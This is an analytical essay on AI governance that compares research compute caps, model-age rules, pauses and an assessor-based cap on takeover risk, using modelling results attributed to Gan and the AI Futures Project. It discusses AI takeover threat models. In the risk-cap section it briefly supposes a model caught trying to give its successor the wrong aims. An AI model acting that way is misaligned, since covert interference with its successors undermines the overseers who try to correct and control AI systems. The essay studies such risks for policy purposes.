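Luuk's main argument against limiting intelligence also doesn't apply well to limits on companies. Luuk argues that if AI improves itself very fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and that if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge have time to work. But a waiting period or a research compute cap would be in place before a fast takeoff began, and could slow it down. That would give companies more time to install the approvals and permissions that Luuk recommends.

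Limits on the speed of research can overlap with limits on what a model controls. A rule that bars a new model from a company's training code imposes both. Limits on control should take priority when a model is already dangerous, while limits on speed help with models that nobody has built yet. The simulation leaves out competition between companies and does not represent any real AI system, so it cannot show how much of each kind of limit is best.

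### When each limit gains its time

By the AI Futures Project's analysis, a fixed research share gains most of its time while models are weak, and a rule on model age slows progress more later on, when the group thinks time is most valuable. Gan's equations help explain the difference. In the main scenario, progress accelerates so strongly that a company at full speed spends 15 of the 18 months on the first half of the capability range. Solving the equations for two rules that each add a year gives:

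| Months spent | Full speed | Research limited to 7.7% of computing power | Research with 21-month-old models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the capability range | 15.1 | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Second half | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Total | 18 | 30 | 30 |

The fixed share adds eleven months to the first half, where the company was already spending most of its time, and less than one month to the second. It makes progress about 2.5 times slower at the start but about 1.3 times slower at the end, because the company reaches the later levels with more chips than it would have had at full speed. The age rule adds between four and five months to the second half, because a 21-month-old model is furthest behind when capability is rising fastest. At full speed, three quarters of the total hazard also falls in the second half.

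The age rule is still not safer in every case, because spending a month with a dangerous model is itself dangerous. Gan calculates the value of a one-month pause as the future hazard that its lessons would remove, minus the hazard during the pause. In the main scenario, this value is highest at the start and becomes negative shortly before month 16. By then, the current model is already dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

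A later pause is better if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weak models lose their value. In a scenario where productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9.2, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. An immediate pause does almost as well, lowering it by 44.8 points.

A government that waits may also miss its chance. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists the spread of hardware and continued algorithmic progress among the likely reasons governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. But Bostrom points out that if an early pause seems pointless, people may be less willing to accept another when they need it.

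An age rule partly addresses this concern because it can start early and have little effect until progress speeds up. But its benefit depends on what else the company does. Gan tested the rules in ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research. The age rule's effect ranged from raising the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points to lowering it by 36. A rule that limited capabilities research and also reserved 25 per cent of computing power for safety lowered the chance in all ten versions, by 15 to 71 points. This is a good reason to combine an age rule with a minimum for safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests companies could.

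### Limiting risk instead of speed

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered it ideal to regulate risk directly, but recommended starting with simpler rules because regulating risk would take more preparation. Several independent assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's plans over a coming period, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, racing through the final stage of development carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap would reduce this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, this averages about 1 per cent per company per month.

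Unlike a speed limit such as a cap on research compute, a cap on estimated risk would reward companies for taking precautions. Suppose a company catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims. Slowing down would help, but the company should stop using the model until it has fixed the fault. The risk cap would require this unless the company found another way to lower the estimate. It would also let the company go faster if it chose designs that are less efficient but easier to supervise.

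The plan works only if the assessors' estimates are accurate. If a company keeps to a true risk of 1 per cent a month for 18 months, the cumulative risk is 17 per cent. If the assessors estimate 1 per cent a month but the true risk is 5 per cent, the cumulative risk is 60 per cent, even though the company has complied throughout. An average can also hide serious disagreement, since estimates of 0.1 and 1.9 per cent average 1 per cent.

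Assessors have little experience of putting numbers on such risks, and a METR assessment that the AI Futures Project cites contains no numerical estimates. If a company or a hostile government pressed an assessor for a particular figure, it would be hard to prove that the judgement was biased, whereas an auditor can count chips. Because each estimate covers a short period, the cap also gives companies little reason to invest in alignment research that takes years.

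Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about independent approval within one country, since regulators already approve aircraft and nuclear power stations. Approval is much harder between rival countries. An international assessor might have to see the secrets behind an American model to judge whether it is safe, and the United States would expect those secrets to reach China.

### How much safety research a risk cap needs

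Even perfect assessors could not guarantee that a cap on risk would keep delays acceptable. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no milestone by more than a year. The one-year limit represents the lead over a foreign rival.

In the main scenario, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling if nobody had done any safety research, so researchers must halve it almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all the company's computing power, and the whole task takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can both keep the hazard within the ceiling and limit the delay to a year.

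One plan comes close to this minimum. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Development takes only an eighth of its computing power, because the company now has four times as much, and the rest goes to safety. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the scenario's full-speed case.

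Customers would get no service for the entire 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would otherwise have had. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the company would need to spend only seven and a half months on safety alone and could then return 39 per cent of its computing power to customers. They would lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 per cent.

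All these results depend on how much safety research reduces later hazard, which Gan says nobody has measured. Gan chose a value to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that its risk cap would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 per cent. At that value, a month of safety research with 5 per cent of computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. A company that slows down to stay under the ceiling falls 25 months behind if the true figure is half as large, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as large.

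The year of early research is also less useful if its lessons don't apply to stronger models. In a version of the model without step hazard where half the knowledge fades, the plan fails even at the assumed productivity. The model also leaves out the possibility that companies disobey or that assessors measure hazard inaccurately.

Under a limit on computing power, the risk depends instead on how productive safety research turns out to be, because the limit fixes when new capabilities arrive, at least in Gan's model. A regulator could choose better between the two kinds of rule if it knew how much recent safety research has reduced dangerous behaviour and whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.
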